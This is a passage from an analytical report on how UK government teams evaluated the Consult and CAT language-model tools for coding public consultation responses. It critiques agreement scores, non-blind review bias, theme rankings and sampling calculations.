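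CAT processes the same responses several times in different orders and combines the themes from each pass. It also lists "golden insights", which are rare themes that could still matter for policy. Officials check its lists while reading a random sample of responses. To assign themes to responses, CAT runs the model several times and keeps only the themes that a majority of runs assign.

### The test on disability benefits

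Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation on health and disability benefits that had 17 free-text questions. Altogether, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers. They saw each answer with the themes Consult had assigned already ticked, and they could change the ticks.

| Phase | Answers | Comparison | Identical themes | F1 |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
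| Double review | 17,000 | One reviewer with another | 65% | 0.710 |
| Single review | 70,738 | Consult with one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |

The team calculated F1 for each answer and averaged the results. Consult's score was higher than the score between reviewers, so the team concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

In the single review, reviewers added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498, so by their standard Consult missed themes about three times as often as it wrongly applied them. They also marked 4.5% of answers, about 3,200, as containing a point that no listed theme covered.

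The reviews had begun before the consultation closed, and later answers might have differed from earlier ones, so one reviewer checked 200 answers to each question after it closed. F1 in this check was 0.849. Consult's F1 was also about the same for answers from people who reported a disability (0.819) and people who did not (0.815).

### Why the order of themes mattered more than the counts

Officials mainly want to know which concerns are most common, so the team ranked each question's themes by frequency, once using Consult's labels and once using the reviewers' edited labels, and measured how far each theme moved. They would worry if the top theme dropped to third place, but not if its count was 280 instead of 300. The 140 themes in the comparison moved half a place on average, and only four moved more than two places.

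This is a sensible way to set an acceptable error level, because it is based on how officials will use the result. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the percentages don't measure public opinion anyway. Themes also keep their ranks if a tool misses the same share of each one.

However, a small average difference between rankings can hide an important one. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. On one question, Consult's ranking of themes differed from the reviewers' by only 0.4 places on average, but the top two themes were swapped. Consult counted 318 mentions of one and 277 of the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329. An official who relied on Consult would have named the wrong theme as the most common.

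Ranks also don't show how far apart themes are. A theme could fall from 30% of answers to 20% and still be second. But when themes are nearly tied, a few wrong labels can reorder them. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which used Consult to help analyse views on the water industry, published the top themes in 361 answers to one question. The third, fourth and fifth appeared in 11%, 10% and 9% of answers, so only about four answers separated each from the next.

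The DWP comparison left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers to a question, because a small change in a rare theme's count can move it many places in the ranking. This makes the average more stable, but in a question with 5,000 answers, it would exclude a theme raised by 249 people. A rare theme may be the most useful one to officials, such as a warning that a rule would accidentally exclude people with an uncommon illness. The evaluation also doesn't specify whose labels decided which themes fell below 5%. If they were Consult's, a theme that it mostly missed could have been left out of the comparison.

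The cut-off makes it hard to tell whether Consult had improved since the Scottish test, which had no cut-off. In that test, themes moved an average of 0.4 to 1.25 places, depending on the question, and some moved five places.

### Was Consult as good as a person?

The comparison between Consult and the reviewers is less fair than it looks, because the reviewers edited Consult's labels. This problem follows from the published design, although the evaluation doesn't discuss it. The table shows the F1 scores that would result from different edits if Consult assigned themes A and B to an answer.

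| What the two reviewers do | Consult with a reviewer, on average | Reviewer with reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| One adds C, the other adds D | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| One adds C, the other changes nothing | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Both add C | 0.80 | 1.00 |

When two reviewers make different changes to Consult's answers, each is closer to Consult than to the other reviewer. If each reviewer changed a random 27% of answers, and they never made the same change, each would match Consult on 73% of answers but the other reviewer on only 53%. Consult would then seem more consistent than people even if it were no better at the task. In the DWP test, reviewers matched each other on 65% of answers, so they must often have kept the same answers or made the same changes.

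The water commission's results show how much of the agreement between people can come from the tool. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of reviewers on 83% of responses, while the groups agreed with each other on only 55%. But Consult had two chances to match, and it agreed with the individual groups on 64% and 69% of responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Insights*. Together these figures imply that both groups left Consult's labels unchanged on about 50% of responses and made the same change on only about 5%, so nearly all their agreement came from accepting the same labels. The F1 scores, which were 0.79 and 0.82 between Consult and each group and 0.74 between the two groups, have the same weakness.

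Another problem with the DWP comparison is that its two scores come from different phases. Officials gave further feedback on the themes between the phases, so the themes may have been clearer by the time reviewers scored Consult. The team ran the same two phases on answers that people submitted through an outside campaign, and for those answers the choice of phase changes the result completely.

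| Campaign answers | F1 |
|---|---:|
| Double review: reviewer with reviewer | about 0.48 |
| Double review: Consult with each reviewer | about 0.46 and 0.42 |
| Single review: Consult with one reviewer | about 0.86 |

On the same answers, Consult agreed with the reviewers slightly less than they agreed with each other. The headline result compares the single-review score with the agreement between reviewers, which would make Consult look almost twice as good as a person. The evaluation doesn't explain why the score rose so much. The low scores in the double review show that reviewers were willing to change a lot of labels, and they probably made many of the same corrections.

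The Incubator for AI says it compared reviewers with each other because assigning themes is subjective and a reviewer's label isn't necessarily correct. This comparison doesn't account for the influence of labels that both reviewers could see. There is some evidence that reviewers weren't just approving what was on the screen. They typically took 19 seconds per answer but spent longer on long ones, and even when they moved on within five seconds they made 0.4 changes on average. Still, someone who reads carefully may accept a debatable theme that they wouldn't have thought of themselves, which is a mild form of automation bias.

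An earlier and much smaller test is more informative, because people chose the themes for each response themselves. In November 2024, two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the reference answers. DSIT reports that Consult matched the senior adviser 62% of the time, while the two advisers matched the senior adviser 70–73% of the time. The two advisers matched each other only 62% of the time, so by that standard Consult was about as good as a person. The measure gave no credit for partial matches, and Consult was using the older model GPT-4o at the time.

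In the Scottish test, Consult's F1 was 0.76, and reviewers left its labels unchanged on 60% of responses. Only one person checked each response, so there was no score between two reviewers to compare this with. Makinson and colleagues cite a score of 0.81 between two reviewers in an earlier test, but on different material. The Scottish reviewers added the label "Other" to 14% of responses. They later decided that Consult's longer list of themes had already covered most of these points, and that they should have changed its themes less.

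### Blind and non-blind scores for the transport tool

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports both a blind test, in which people labelled the responses without seeing CAT's output, and a non-blind test, in which researchers corrected CAT's labels during real consultations.

| | Blind | Non-blind |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
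| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The two tests used different questions and themes, so the gap of 0.18 doesn't measure the effect of seeing the tool's labels. Crowd workers had labelled eight of the questions in the blind test, and they often disagreed with each other. On the other three, which the department's own researchers had labelled, CAT's average F1 was 0.82. The non-blind test also used themes that CAT had generated and officials had revised, which may be easier for a model to apply than the human-written themes in the blind test.

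Even so, only the blind test exposed how often CAT assigned themes that people had not chosen. These made up nearly three in ten of the themes it assigned. Reviewers who see such a theme already assigned may leave it in place if it seems defensible. The department acknowledges that CAT's labels could have influenced reviewers, but points out that the reviewers knew the policy area well.

CAT and people agreed on 93% of all labels in the blind test. But most labels only record that a theme is absent, so a tool that assigned no themes would also score well. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The department could compare CAT's kappa with a human kappa on ten questions.

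| Responses | Did people see CAT's labels? | People with people | CAT with people |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Eight questions, trained crowd workers | No | 0.34–0.54 | 0.37–0.56 |
| A question on transport strategy, two researchers | No | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| A survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine | Yes, when checking CAT | 0.75 | 0.92 |

CAT did slightly better than the crowd workers on all eight of their questions. This is good evidence because nobody had seen CAT's labels. CAT did clearly worse than the two researchers, but they had developed the list of themes together, and the human comparison covers only 50 responses. CAT beat professional researchers only where they had seen its labels.

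A blind test of Consult on a new consultation could be small. Once the themes were final, two officials could each label the same 500 random answers from scratch, less than 3% of the number that DWP's reviewers read twice. Judging by the precision of the DWP test, the F1 score between the two officials would have a margin of error of about ±0.04.

### How many responses to read

A tool can't assign a theme that isn't on its list, so wrong labels matter less if the list is incomplete. In the blind test, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified (75%), and about half of its themes matched none of theirs. Some of the unmatched themes may have been real ones that people had overlooked or considered unimportant, and others may have been mistakes. Another language model judged which themes matched, so these figures are approximate.

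Officials therefore read a random sample of responses to look for missing themes. To decide how many to read, the department simulated 200,000 combinations of a consultation and a sample, varying the number of themes, how common they were and the size of the sample. It then fitted a statistical model to predict when a sample would contain at least 95% of the themes. In its example, a consultation has 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, each appearing in at least 5% of responses. Officials would need to read 120 responses to be 95% confident that every theme appears at least once in the sample.

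A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. If a theme appears in 5% of responses, the chance that n random responses all lack it is 0.95ⁿ. For 15 such themes,

chance that at least one is absent ≤ 15 × 0.95ⁿ

which falls below 5% at 112 responses. The result depends heavily on how rare a main theme can be.

| Rarest main theme appears in | Responses to read for 15 themes |
|---:|---:|
| 10% of responses | 55 |
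| 5% | 112 |
| 2% | 283 |
| 1% | 568 |

The theme review took officials an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses, so 120 responses would take about three hours and 568 would take about fifteen. The department treats its figure as a starting point, and officials keep reading if they are still finding new themes.

A reader may not recognise a theme that appears only once in the sample. If readers need to see a theme twice, and all 15 themes appear in exactly 5% of responses, there is about a one in five chance that 120 responses will be too few for at least one of them. The 95% standard also allows a sample to miss one theme if there are 20 or more.

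### What the confidence intervals leave out

For each theme, CAT reports the share of responses that mention it, with a 95% confidence interval. To calculate the interval, CAT draws 1,000 random samples from the labelled responses, with repeats allowed, and works out the theme's share in each. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these shares.

The Department for Transport explains that the interval covers sampling uncertainty, which is how much the share might change with a different but comparable set of responses. It doesn't cover systematic labelling errors. For the archive of 10,000 documents, where the model marked 13.5% as relevant, this method would give an interval from about 12.8% to 14.2%, which excludes the true 10%. Officials could correct for such errors with a random sample of human labels, but the department made checking the labels optional, preferring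 to spend people's time on the list of themes. Its guidance recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" over exact percentages.

The team had hoped to use the model's probabilities to identify doubtful labels. But the model gave every label they tested a probability close to 100%, including labels that reviewers considered wrong. They now suggest looking at how often different runs of the model vote for different labels.

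Neither team appears to have published a newer test of its tool in 2026. Incubator for AI's list of evaluations, archived in July 2026, includes no evaluation of Consult from after September 2025. Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, archived in September 2026, reports that the team was testing Consult on a small number of live consultations, was accepting no new ones, and planned a wider release in 2027.
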